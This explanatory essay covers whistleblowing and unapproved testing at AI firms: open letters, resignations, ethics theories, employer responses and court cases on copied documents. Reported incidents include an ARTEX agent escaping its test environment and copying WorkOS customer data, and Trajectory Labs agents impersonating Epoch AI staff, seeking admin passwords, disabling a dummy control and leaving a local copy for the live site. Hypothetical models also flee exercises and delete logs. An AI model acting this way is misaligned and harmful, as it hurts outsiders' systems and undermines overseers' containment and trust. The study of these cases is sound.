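On 1 August, Grassley asked Altman whether OpenAI had changed the agreements, how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. An employee who must ask her employer before she can report it to a regulator has very little protection. These letters contain allegations and questions and do not establish that OpenAI broke SEC rules.

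### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). They argued that AI companies knew much about the risks of their systems but had only weak duties to share this information with governments, and no duty to share it with the public. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees. The four who still worked there signed anonymously, which suggests that they feared the retaliation the letter describes.

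The signatories' first request was that companies stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and stop punishing such criticism by interfering with vested equity. OpenAI had conceded most of this twelve days earlier, except for clauses that bound both sides, but its promise didn't bind other companies.

The letter also called for a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. That is a high standard, because employees would need to be able to check for themselves that their employer can't identify them. By late 2026 OpenAI had partly met this demand by setting up a hotline and permitting staff to contact regulators, but its policy still didn't name an independent organisation they could go to. Anthropic's partial policy was narrower.

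Another request was for a culture of open criticism, in which staff could raise risk-related concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. Companies had only partly met this request by late 2026. Anthropic employees were criticising the whole industry under their own names, but OpenAI's written policy still gave staff no general permission to raise concerns about its technology publicly.

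The exception for trade secrets addresses the worry that a warning might help a competitor build the same dangerous technology faster. An employee can often say that a model tried to escape a test without explaining how to train it. But sometimes the warning itself gives away the secret. If an employee reveals that a new training method makes models far better at hacking, competitors learn that the method is worth looking for.

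This worry has grown since 2024, when Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told The New York Times that theft of the company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. Two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Leaked designs and unreported dangers both carry more risk now.

The boldest request was that companies not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that staff should avoid revealing more than necessary and start with an anonymous process once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted staff to keep the freedom to go public. OpenAI had not agreed to this by late 2026, and its policy still counted such disclosures as misconduct unless the law protected them.

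A company and an employee could easily disagree about when a process has failed. To the company, a process works if the right people hear the concern and make a decision, even if they decide to do nothing, but the employee may consider doing nothing a failure. By the letter's standard, OpenAI's process is inadequate until it includes an independent organisation. An OpenAI employee could therefore argue that she may go straight to the public, though OpenAI would presumably call that a leak.

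### Resigning and speaking

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on social media that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said that staff at OpenAI did not grasp what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic understood the risks but were racing to build powerful AI first because they trusted nobody else to do it. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

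Two of his colleagues publicly backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. Nolan observed that the worry was not new, since a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers had found similar figures. It was more unusual for two managers to say such things about the company while still working there.

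Resigning has advantages as a way to warn people. The company can't dismiss someone who has left, and Coxon's main claims were opinions about how people behave, which are much harder to call trade secrets than a file of test results. However, although millions of people learned that an insider was frightened, the reported posts didn't identify a training run or a missing safeguard that a regulator could inspect. A person who resigns also can no longer see what the company does next. If the most worried people keep leaving, those who remain will be less worried on average, and the next danger may get less attention.

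Hubinger and Marks also helped with the problem that an insider who sounds the alarm may be wrong. Suppose 50 researchers know about a safe training run, and each has a 2% chance of mistakenly deciding that it is dangerous enough to reveal. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the public waited for two researchers to raise the same alarm, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 26%.

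In practice colleagues read the same documents and talk to each other, so their mistakes won't be independent, and a second person's judgement adds less than these figures imply. Still, false alarms are a better reason to check warnings than to punish the people who give them. A company can answer a mistaken warning in public, but it can do little for people who never hear a correct one.

### When may an employee speak, and when must she?

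Philosophers disagree about why an employee should ever break her employer's confidence. Richard De George, a business ethicist, looked mainly at the harm she might prevent. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his rule of thumb for engineers and other workers in large corporations, who may go public about the safety of a product if three conditions hold:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
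2. They have made their concerns known to their superiors.
3. They got no satisfaction and then exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

De George thought going public becomes a duty only if two more conditions hold. The employee must have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong. There must also be strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

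Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argued that the standard theory of whistleblowing clashes with what people know about real whistleblowers. One problem he raised is that whistleblowers often fail to prevent harm. His test case was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified to the commission investigating the Challenger shuttle disaster, too late to save the crew. Defenders of the standard theory reply that Davis misread both the theory and the famous cases.

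Davis argued that a whistleblower's obligation comes "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm", as quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*. On his theory, she must reveal what she knows if she believes that her organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks publicly. This obligation applies only if her beliefs are justified and true, she belongs to the organisation voluntarily, and she learned what she reveals through her work there. Unlike De George, Davis doesn't require evidence that speaking out will prevent harm.

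### A lawful training run

Imagine Ines, a researcher at a frontier developer, writes tasks that train a model to find security holes. In 2 of 40 pilot runs, the model tried to reach computers outside the exercise. The company plans a much larger run in which it will monitor only a sample of the model's actions. No law forbids this. Ines warns her manager, then the compliance team, then the board's safety committee. The committee reads her evidence, decides that full monitoring would cost too much, and lets the run start on Monday.

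De George's conditions, read somewhat loosely, probably permit Ines to go public. A training run isn't a product, but TU Delft's restatement of his guidelines also covers harm from an organisation's policy, including harm to bystanders. The condition that the run *will* do serious harm is harder to meet, because Ines has evidence only of a risk. Few warnings about AI could meet that condition if it required certainty, so it makes sense to count a serious risk to strangers as enough.

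On De George's account, she has no duty to speak. Her records show what the model tried to do, but a reasonable observer might still agree with the committee about the cost of monitoring. She also has little reason to think publicity would stop a lawful run.

Davis could well reach the opposite conclusion. If exposing strangers to this risk is seriously wrong, Ines is helping to do it, because the model will train on tasks she wrote. She would then have to say so publicly, even if the company ignores her and starts on Monday.

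De George and Davis can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose Theo, who maintains the company's payroll software, comes across the same records along with proof that the committee misunderstood them. He takes them to the board without success, and he knows that a regulator would halt the run if the records became public. De George would say that Theo has a duty to publish them, but Davis's theory gives him no such duty, since payroll software contributes little to the run and he didn't learn about it through his work.

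Resigning would also matter more to Davis. According to CIO Wiki, he holds that only people still inside a firm can blow the whistle on it. Ines could stop writing tasks by resigning, but if she spoke out afterwards she would no longer count as a whistleblower, even though her warning would be just as useful. Coxon urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or call for different conditions, which is somewhat similar to Davis's concern with taking part.

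Ines lost the argument, and the company might say that is all that happened. On Davis's theory, she has no duty to go public if the committee was right, however strongly she feels. De George asks her to try every internal channel, but he doesn't treat the board's answer as final. His position seems better suited to this case, because the committee was deciding how much risk to impose on people outside the company who had no say in it. An argument about which programming language to use would have affected only the company.

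Ines could also warn people without publishing her tasks. She could say that the model tried to leave its exercise in 2 of 40 pilot runs, and that the company will watch only some of what it does in the larger run. That would still reveal confidential information, and she might lose her job for it, but it would tell a competitor very little about how to train the model.

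## How employers have responded to unapproved work

Mara and Ines are invented, and there seems to be no confirmed public case of a leading AI company dismissing someone just for running an unapproved experiment. Google's dismissals of Margaret Mitchell and Blake Lemoine come fairly close, but in both cases Google complained about how they had handled confidential information.

The closest cases involve an intern accused of wrecking training runs, two unreviewed edits to a chatbot, a university experiment on unsuspecting Reddit users, and two tests in which outside researchers' AI agents reached other people's systems. Only the intern is known to have lost his job.

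### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance dismissed Tian Keyu, a Peking University student, from an internship in its commercial technology department in August 2024. It says that he tampered with code in June and July to disrupt the department's model training. The case became public in October, when posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had planted malicious code in the company's training system and caused up to $10 million in damage. According to Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, some posts added that he had sat through meetings about the problem "pretending to be clueless". ByteDance confirmed the dismissal but called the rumoured losses, and the claim that 8,000 graphics chips were involved, seriously exaggerated. It said that its commercial projects and large models were unaffected.

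If ByteDance's account is right, this was sabotage that no manager would have approved, but the case shows how severely an employer can respond. In November ByteDance circulated an internal disciplinary notice that gave the intern's surname and attributed his actions to unhappiness with how his team allocated resources. It also reported him to his university and two industry bodies, according to Chen in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*. One of those bodies is an anti-fraud alliance whose members include Alibaba, so the report may have reached other potential employers.

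ByteDance then sued in a court in Beijing's Haidian district, seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, another 20,000 yuan in expenses, and a public apology. TechNode reported that legal experts thought the sum matched direct losses such as wasted computing power. It is about a ninth of the rumoured $10 million, which gives some support to ByteDance's claim that people had exaggerated the damage, although companies sometimes sue only for what they can prove.

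Tian repeatedly denied the accusation. A company insider told Yicai that he blamed another intern and complained to the police that he had been defamed. The insider said ByteDance sued because it was alarmed by how little Tian understood the seriousness of what had happened. Chen also reported, citing an unnamed source, that Tian's repeated denials led to the lawsuit.

Punishing denial makes sense if the company has the right person, for the same reason that leniency towards people who confess does. But an innocent intern would also have denied it, perhaps even more stubbornly, and a company that sues over denial will treat an innocent intern worse than a guilty one who confesses. The published accounts rely on ByteDance's notice and unnamed insiders, with no logs that an outsider could check, so they don't show whether Tian was guilty.

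In December 2024, while the suit was still open, a paper with Tian as the first of five authors won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. It describes generating images by predicting a coarse version and then progressively finer ones. The ByteDance department that had dismissed him published the paper jointly with Peking University. NeurIPS said that its award committees had judged papers on scientific merit without considering who wrote them, so the award isn't evidence about what he did that summer. It does show that other researchers still recognised his work after the dismissal and lawsuit.

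### Two edits to Grok

xAI has twice blamed an employee for changing Grok's prompt without permission. In February 2025 users found that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, wrote on X that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that the company had removed it once users pointed it out. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet fully absorbed xAI's culture.

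The May 2025 edit was worse because it led Grok to show claims about "white genocide" to people who had asked about something else. xAI said the edit had instructed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. Users again noticed before the company said anything.

This time xAI promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems its automated systems missed, and publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that anyone could read and criticise each change.

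The promise of review is the most important because it is the only one that takes effect before users see anything. It sounds much like the code review that somebody had just bypassed, so it would help only if it was harder to avoid, and outsiders could tell little about that from the announcement. Babuschkin's comment about culture may explain part of the problem. If xAI thought in February that one new colleague's habits had caused the trouble, it had less reason to look for a weakness in its software that anyone could exploit.

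Publishing the prompts lets outsiders catch a bad instruction if Grok is actually using the published version, but it doesn't stop xAI from approving one. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI apologised and blamed an update to its own code, and didn't claim that anyone had skipped a review.

xAI has not said who made the May edit or what happened to them, and it could have ordinary reasons for that, including the employee's privacy. But Musk had made similar claims about South Africa himself, and some outsiders doubted that the editor had acted against the company's wishes. The change history would probably show whether they had, but xAI kept it private.

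The silence could also matter to xAI's other employees. Suppose xAI later dismissed an engineer for an unreviewed edit, but she believed the real reason was that she had complained about safety. To show that the edit was a pretext, she would want to know whether the person responsible for the May edit had kept their job. xAI hasn't published this, so she would probably need a court order to find out.

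### A covert experiment on Reddit

Academics who experiment on people normally have to show their plans to an ethics committee first. Researchers at the University of Zurich did so, but many people still call their experiment unauthorised.

Over about four months from late 2024, researchers used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Some accounts posed as people with invented personal histories, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a second model guessed details such as the target's age, sex and politics from their old posts, so that the model writing the comment could tailor its argument. According to a draft of the results, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as those written by people.

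The experiment lacked several kinds of permission. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research wrote in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) that it took place without the community's knowledge or consent, and that nothing labelled the bots as AI. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. The moderators say the ethics committee had reviewed a plan for arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without asking the committee again.

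That last failure is the closest to unapproved work inside a company. The committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow Reddit's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. A researcher could therefore have completed the approval process, ignored most of the advice, and truthfully said that a committee had reviewed the study.

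The researchers wrote to the forum's moderators to disclose the experiment, but only after they had collected their data. The moderators complained to the university, then told the forum on 26 April 2025. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It said its committee would be stricter in future and would coordinate with online communities before such studies began. It declined to block publication, arguing that the results were important and the risks small.

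Outsiders were much harsher. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company planned to make formal legal demands, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The researchers then decided not to publish.

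Giving up the paper may well have hurt the researchers more than the warning did, since academics build their careers on publications. Losing the result also deters other researchers who would accept a mild penalty to get one. But without the paper, other scientists can't properly check a striking claim about how well AI persuades people, and the researchers have already tried the arguments on Reddit users.

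A company could copy this by refusing to use results from unapproved tests, but that would be a bad idea for safety work. If Mara's employer threw away her finding that the model had deleted its logs, it would punish her by ignoring a danger to its customers.

### Why unapproved work is rarely research misconduct

The US federal policy on research misconduct, which dates from 2000, defines it as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing or reviewing research, or in reporting the results. An experiment that nobody approved does not meet this definition unless it also involves one of the three. Fabrication means making up data. Falsification means manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or leaving out data, so that the record no longer represents the research accurately. Plagiarism means taking other people's ideas or words without credit.

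A finding of misconduct also has to meet three conditions:

1. The conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the research community concerned.
2. The person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
3. The evidence makes the allegation more likely true than not.

The policy excludes honest errors and differences of opinion.

Under this definition, whether work is research misconduct does not depend on permission. A researcher who runs a test her employer has forbidden commits no research misconduct if she reports every result truthfully. Making up results is misconduct even when the work was fully approved. Mara's Saturday test would be research misconduct only if she misrepresented it, for example by writing that the monitor had been on.

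Sabotage is different because it can corrupt the research record. In 2011 the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees research funded by the country's public health agencies, found that a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan had committed research misconduct by tampering with a colleague's cell cultures, which a hidden camera had filmed him doing. If someone in a federally funded laboratory did what ByteDance accuses Tian of doing, investigators could plausibly call it falsification, because a colleague would unknowingly be recording results from a training run that had been tampered with.

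The federal policy covers research that the US government funds or conducts, so it mostly doesn't apply to a company experimenting with its own money. Separate US regulations protect participants in federally supported studies, generally by requiring an ethics board to review the plan and participants to give informed consent. A researcher who ignores these requirements has broken the regulations even if she reports her data honestly. The Zurich researchers worked under Swiss rules, and the complaint against them was about deceiving people, not faking results.

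An employer can still dismiss someone for breaking its approval rules. But if it announces that she committed research misconduct, other scientists will probably assume she faked something, and she may find it hard to get another research job.

### The agent that entered WorkOS

In both incidents of October 2026, the missing permission was from the organisation whose systems the agents reached. That organisation didn't employ the researchers, so it couldn't dismiss them.

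WorkOS, a US company that sells tools to software developers, found on 30 October that someone had been copying customer data from an internal sales application. An employee had noticed unusually heavy use, but only after the bulk download had ended, according to the Hungarian news site Origo. The data included names, email addresses, phone numbers and parts of sales and support conversations. WorkOS traced the first confirmed access to 25 October.

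A security researcher then came forward. They had been running benchmark tests on ARTEX, an AI tool that looks for weaknesses in computer systems and tries to exploit them. WorkOS said that the agent "escaped its isolated testing environment" and that its contact with the company was unintended, as quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The researcher said they had deleted the data and shared it with nobody.

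An outside forensic firm compared the researcher's timings, requests and other traces with WorkOS's own logs and confirmed that the agent was the researcher's. It is less clear how much blame the researcher deserves. Nobody has published how the agent got out, which barrier failed or how the researcher had set up the test, and the only evidence that the data was deleted is the researcher's word, as menow.fr's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS* pointed out. This was an honest accident if the researcher had checked the test's isolation carefully and it failed in some obscure way, but they should have foreseen the danger if they had left an ordinary internet connection open.

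It is not clear exactly when the researcher confessed, but it must have been within a week of the bulk download, because WorkOS named the cause in an update on 6 November. That is within the ten days that pilots have to report under the US aviation scheme. But WorkOS had published a notice about the breach before that update, and the researcher may have learned from the notice what the agent had done. Admitting a breach that the victim is already investigating takes less courage than reporting one that nobody has noticed. The confession was still useful, because it let WorkOS tell its customers that their details had probably not gone to a criminal.

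WorkOS reportedly responded mostly by fixing its own systems. It admitted that the application should not have been reachable from the internet, that a guessable credential meant for developers still worked, that nothing limited how fast someone could request data, and that it had detected the problem late. It has since taken its internal tools off the public internet, replaced the credentials, and begun using ARTEX to test its own systems. The researcher still had no permission to access the application, but the failures WorkOS admitted weaken any case it could make for severely punishing someone who got in by accident.

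### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tested whether AI agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It told the agents, which it says ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to fetch the official answers to problems that didn't exist, and never to stop or give up. The problems were supposedly from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. On 20 October, about 40 agents searched for the answers on Epoch AI's real website, and some tried to get administrators' passwords.

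Epoch AI noticed the activity and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours it received 487 messages, some from agents pretending to be Epoch AI employees, and 36,411 requests to a part of the site it had set up as a decoy. Trajectory Labs discovered the activity when it read the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch AI the next morning, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*.

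The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the website. On 23 October some agents worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one. From 26 October Epoch AI took part in further tests, knowing that the agents would have internet access, and the agents sent the copy more than 65,000 requests.

Epoch AI received more traffic from the tests it had agreed to than from the one it hadn't. Its consent did not make the agents behave better, but it let Epoch AI prepare for the tests and decide to accept the risk for the sake of the research. Epoch AI could not accept that risk for others, and an agent that gets around its restrictions may reach the website of someone who has not agreed to any test.

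In a further set of tests with no internet connection, agents still tried to disable a dummy control that appeared to be blocking their access, and succeeded in all three completed runs. The researchers could therefore have seen agents defying restrictions without exposing anyone's website, which makes starting with a live connection harder to defend.

Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs admitted acting without Epoch AI's prior authorisation and without enough extra safeguards. Trajectory Labs now recommends strictly isolated environments for such tests, even when they aren't about hacking. On 2 November it suspended all its tests for misaligned behaviour until it had assessed the risks and added protections. No individual employee seems to have broken an internal rule.

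The summary of Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* lists three events in October and says that the agents accessed no private data. Epoch AI has not independently verified which models were involved. The models' identity matters more to Google than to Trajectory Labs, which was responsible for the test regardless of the model.

Cooperation was probably easier because both organisations study AI and wanted to know what the agents would do. A bank that received 36,411 requests from an outside experiment might have called the police. By contrast, OpenAI faces a lawsuit over its own official tests. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company failed to contain its agents and cites more than 80 episodes in which he says it lost control of them, TecnoAndroid reported.

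### What the cases have in common

| Case | Missing approval | How it came to light | Known response | Still disputed or unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | None that anyone would have given | Social media posts, after the dismissal | Dismissal, reports to his university and industry bodies, lawsuit | Whether Tian did it |
| Grok edit, February 2025 | A colleague's agreement | Users read the prompt | xAI reversed the edit and criticised the employee publicly | Whether xAI disciplined the employee |
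| Grok edit, May 2025 | Code review | Users saw Grok's answers | xAI promised review, monitoring and published prompts | Who made the edit, and what happened to them |
| Zurich experiment, 2024–25 | Users' consent, moderators' agreement, review of a later change | Researchers told the moderators afterwards | Formal warning; researchers withheld the paper | Whether the results justified the deception |
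| WorkOS breach, October 2026 | WorkOS's permission | An employee noticed; the researcher then came forward | WorkOS fixed its systems; no reported penalty for the researcher | How the agent escaped |
| Trajectory Labs tests, October 2026 | Epoch AI's consent | Epoch AI noticed; Trajectory Labs reported it the next morning | Joint tests, then a suspension of testing | Which models were involved |

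The cases in the table differ in too many ways to show whether admitting to unapproved work leads to better treatment. Tian denied everything and was sued, while the researcher in the WorkOS case and Trajectory Labs came forward and received cooperation. But ByteDance accuses Tian of deliberate damage, whereas the other two cases were accidents. Tian's employer could also dismiss him, while WorkOS and Epoch AI had no such power over the people who tested on their systems. These differences alone could explain the different treatment.

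The cases also became public for reasons largely unrelated to how employers usually behave. Four of the six involved outsiders who saw something strange on a public website or chatbot, or whose data went missing. Rumours exposed the ByteDance case, and the Zurich researchers had to tell the moderators if they wanted to publish. If someone runs an unapproved test on an isolated machine and only gets a reminder from the team lead, nobody outside the company has a reason to hear of it. A dismissal could also stay private if the researcher signs a settlement and finds another job.

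The lack of a confirmed dismissal for an unapproved experiment is weak evidence that companies don't dismiss people for it. Suppose leading AI companies had dismissed 20 people for this, and each case had a 5% chance of becoming public, which is a guess. The chance that none became public would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 60 dismissals, it would be under 5%. On these assumptions, the lack of confirmed cases is evidence against a large number of dismissals, but only very weak evidence against a handful.

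Six cases are still enough to disprove a few general claims. An organisation can respond to unapproved work without dismissing anyone, as the University of Zurich did. Someone whose agent has taken a company's data can come forward and help the investigation. And an employer can blame an unnamed employee, promise better controls and never say whether it punished anyone, so the rest of its staff don't know what would happen to them if they did the same.

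## Whether a good motive excuses an unapproved test

No US court seems to have decided whether a good motive protects a researcher from punishment for testing an AI model without approval. The closest cases involve workers who copied company documents to support a discrimination complaint. In those cases, a good motive helped only if the worker had also acted reasonably.

Someone who breaks a rule to expose a danger usually does more than one thing, and she may be right to do one and wrong to do another. She gathers evidence when she copies a file, searches records or runs a test. She reports it when she gives it to someone who can act on it, such as a compliance officer, a lawyer or a regulator. She publishes it when she makes it public. A careless test can hurt people even if she never tells anyone the result. Publishing can reveal a secret even if she learned it properly. It is also the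 hardest to undo, because she can get a file back from a lawyer but can't withdraw information that the public has already read.

### Two dismissals at Google

Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru, who left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. According to Fortune (2021), Gebru said Google had fired her after she questioned its treatment of Black employees, while Google insisted she had resigned.

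Google locked Mitchell out of her account the following month, saying that activity in it had triggered a security system. Mind Matters' *Another AI Ethics Head at Google Gets Fired Over Diversity Issues* (2021) quotes a report in which a source familiar with the suspension said she had been using a script to search her email for material about Gebru's time at the company. She was looking for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru, according to Android Central's *Google fires another AI Ethics lead while promising to do better* (2021).

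Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021, five weeks after it began its review. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by the "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees", as quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). She wrote on Twitter that Gebru's firing had traumatised the team and that "we are being increasingly punished for that trauma", according to Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021). In January she had publicly mocked the company's efforts to improve its relations with Black Americans.

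The source and Google described different acts, and both may have been right. Mitchell presumably had permission to read her own email, so searching it with a script seems a minor offence at most. Moving colleagues' private data outside the company is more serious, but how serious depends on what the data was and who could see it. Google did not name a recipient in its statement. Her public criticism gave Google another possible reason to want her gone. It would help to know how Google had treated other managers who moved similar files.

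Blake Lemoine's case was mainly about publishing. He worked in Google's Responsible AI group, where he tested a chatbot called LaMDA for discriminatory language, so his conversations with it were part of his job. CNN (2022) reported that after exchanging thousands of messages with LaMDA, he claimed it had become conscious. According to Ars Technica, Google said it had reviewed his claims extensively, found them "wholly unfounded" and spent many months trying to explain this to him.

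Lemoine said he had also given documents to a US senator's office. Google put him on paid leave in June 2022. Within days The Washington Post published his claims and he posted an edited transcript of his conversations with LaMDA online. In July Google dismissed him because he "chose to persistently violate clear employment and data security policies", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google fires software engineer who claimed LaMDA AI chatbot is sentient*.

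He answered that he had only shared a conversation he had had with a coworker, LaMDA, according to TechPowerUp. This argument depends on his being right about LaMDA, since otherwise the transcript shows what an unreleased product can do. Even if he was right, the argument is weak, because companies often forbid staff to publish confidential conversations with human coworkers.

After his dismissal, Lemoine claimed that the chatbot was also racist and biased, according to *Google's AI chatbot* (Prater, 2022). Bias is much easier to test for than consciousness, and someone can be wrong about one and right about the other. After months of arguing with an employee about whether its software has feelings, a company may not listen carefully to his next complaint.

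### Documents taken for a good cause

Kathleen Niswander, a claims handler at the Cincinnati Insurance Company, joined a lawsuit accusing it of pay discrimination against women. She came to believe that her supervisor was retaliating against her. When her lawyers asked for documents that might help the pay case, she had none, but she sent them other papers that reminded her of the alleged retaliation. Some were claim files containing policyholders' private information. The company dismissed her in December 2005 for breaking its privacy policy, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the company in *Niswander v. Cincinnati Ins Co* (2008).

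US discrimination law forbids employers to punish workers for taking part in a discrimination case or for opposing discrimination. The court had to decide whether handing over the files counted as either. It worried that if it protected too much, workers would steal documents as "potential future ammunition". If it protected too little, employers would have a legal excuse for dismissing people who complained. It decided to ask whether Niswander had acted reasonably, and listed six factors:

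1. How she obtained the documents.
2. Who received them.
3. What they contained, including how confidential they were and how relevant to her complaint.
4. Why she handed them over, including whether she was answering a formal request in the lawsuit.
5. What the employer's privacy policy covered.
6. Whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

Only the first two arguably helped her. She had the files for her work, though she had searched them for evidence. She gave them only to her lawyers, but she could have written notes about the incidents without identifying the policyholders.

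The judges compared her with two other employees. One, at Monsanto, came across documents on his work computer that seemed to show a plan to remove older managers. He gave them to his lawyer and refused to return them, and an appeals court let his retaliation claim go ahead. The other, at McDonnell Douglas, went through his supervisor's desk on the night he was denied a promotion, copied a file marked "personal/sensitive" and showed it to a colleague, and he lost his case. All three believed their employers had treated them unlawfully, so a difference in motive doesn't explain why only the Monsanto employee's claim survived.

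The manager who dismissed Niswander testified that he didn't know whom she had given the documents to, or why. This didn't hurt the company's case because, once the court had decided that the law did not protect what she did, the company needed only an honest and reasonably informed belief that she had broken its policy. An employee can therefore lose her job even if she had an excellent motive and her manager never asked about it.

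Joyce Quinlan, head of human resources at Curtiss-Wright, copied far more and won. She believed that the company had discriminated against her by promoting a less qualified man to supervise her, according to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright Corp* (2010). She copied more than 1,800 pages for her lawyers. Later she copied the man's performance appraisal, and her lawyers used it when they questioned him under oath, as the Whistleblowers Blog recounts. The company then dismissed her. The court reinstated a jury's verdict in her favour by five votes to two.

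New Jersey's test has seven factors. Like the federal court, New Jersey judges consider how the employee got the document, what she did with it, what it contained and what the company's policy was. They also weigh the document's relevance against any disruption to the business, according to HRMA-NJ's *New Jersey Supreme Court’s Saavedra Decision Serves as Warning to Employees* (2015). They consider why she copied it instead of describing it to her lawyer, who could then have requested it. Finally, they consider how their ruling would affect the balance between employers' and employees' rights.

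Lawyers disagree about what the law protected. Mondaq reports that it protected the later use of the appraisal by Quinlan's lawyers but not her copying, while Littler, which criticises the decision, says it protected both. On Mondaq's reading, an employer may punish an employee for gathering a document but not for using it in her case, and has to be careful about which it is punishing.

Proskauer (2010), a law firm that had filed a brief for employers in the case, called the test "murky". Employees have at least as much reason to complain, because they must decide whether to copy a document before any judge has weighed the seven factors. An employee who wins may also lose part of the award later. An appeals court reversed the $3,650,318 Quinlan was awarded for future earnings because the jury was improperly instructed, according to Gibbons Law Alert's *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright*.

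Protection from dismissal does not rule out prosecution either. Another New Jersey worker, Saavedra, took documents from the public board that employed her to support a discrimination claim, and a grand jury indicted her for official misconduct and theft. The state's supreme court let the case proceed in 2015, saying that *Quinlan* "did not endorse self-help as an alternative to the legal process", as quoted by JD Supra.

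### Why an experiment is different

Discrimination law doesn't cover most warnings about dangerous AI models, and the whistleblower statutes that might cover them set their own conditions. The factors are still a sensible starting point for an employer deciding how to treat someone who broke a rule for a good reason. But judges wrote the factors for cases about documents, and they fit experiments less well.

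When an employee copies an existing document, the harm depends mostly on who reads the copy, which is why courts care so much about whether she showed it only to her lawyer. An experiment, however, can hurt people before anyone reads the result. A researcher could do well on both relevance and limited disclosure, by obtaining highly relevant evidence and sharing it only with her lawyer, even though the model she was testing had attacked a hospital during the test.

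In one respect, an experimenter has a better excuse than someone who copies files. Niswander could have taken notes instead, but an experimenter has no result to record until she runs the test. US court rules let a person who is suing ask to test relevant items as well as read documents, but the company may have released the model before she has sued and a judge has agreed.

Relevance is also harder to judge. Niswander knew that her files didn't support the pay claim, whereas a researcher often can't tell whether a test will be relevant until she has run it. She may therefore be tempted to keep testing until something looks bad. Suppose a safe model looks unsafe in 5% of tests by chance. A researcher who runs ten independent tests has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one alarming result. She should therefore have a specific reason for suspicion before she starts, and she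 should report all ten tests.

A fair judgment of an experiment would also depend on what harm the researcher should have foreseen, especially to people who hadn't agreed to the risk, and on whether a smaller or safer experiment would have answered her question.

### A sealed test and an open one

Imagine Nadia's company uses its own model to rank its job applicants. She notices that few women reach the interview stage. Without approval, she spends an hour running the model on an isolated company machine, using 500 pairs of invented CVs, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. The model ranks the man higher in 340 pairs. If the names made no difference, the expected number would be 250, and the chance of 340 or more would be less than one in a billion. She sends everything to the compliance team.

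Most of the factors favour her. She already had access to the model, and she told only people whose job is to deal with such problems. Her evidence is directly relevant to a possible breach of discrimination law, she had a reason to look for it, and it contains nothing about a real applicant. Nobody outside the company was in danger.

Her case is weakest on the last item on the federal court's list, because she could have asked for permission. If she had asked and the recruitment team had ignored her for a month, her position would be much stronger. If she never asked because filling in the form was tedious, she deserves a warning. Dismissal would be hard to justify in either case.

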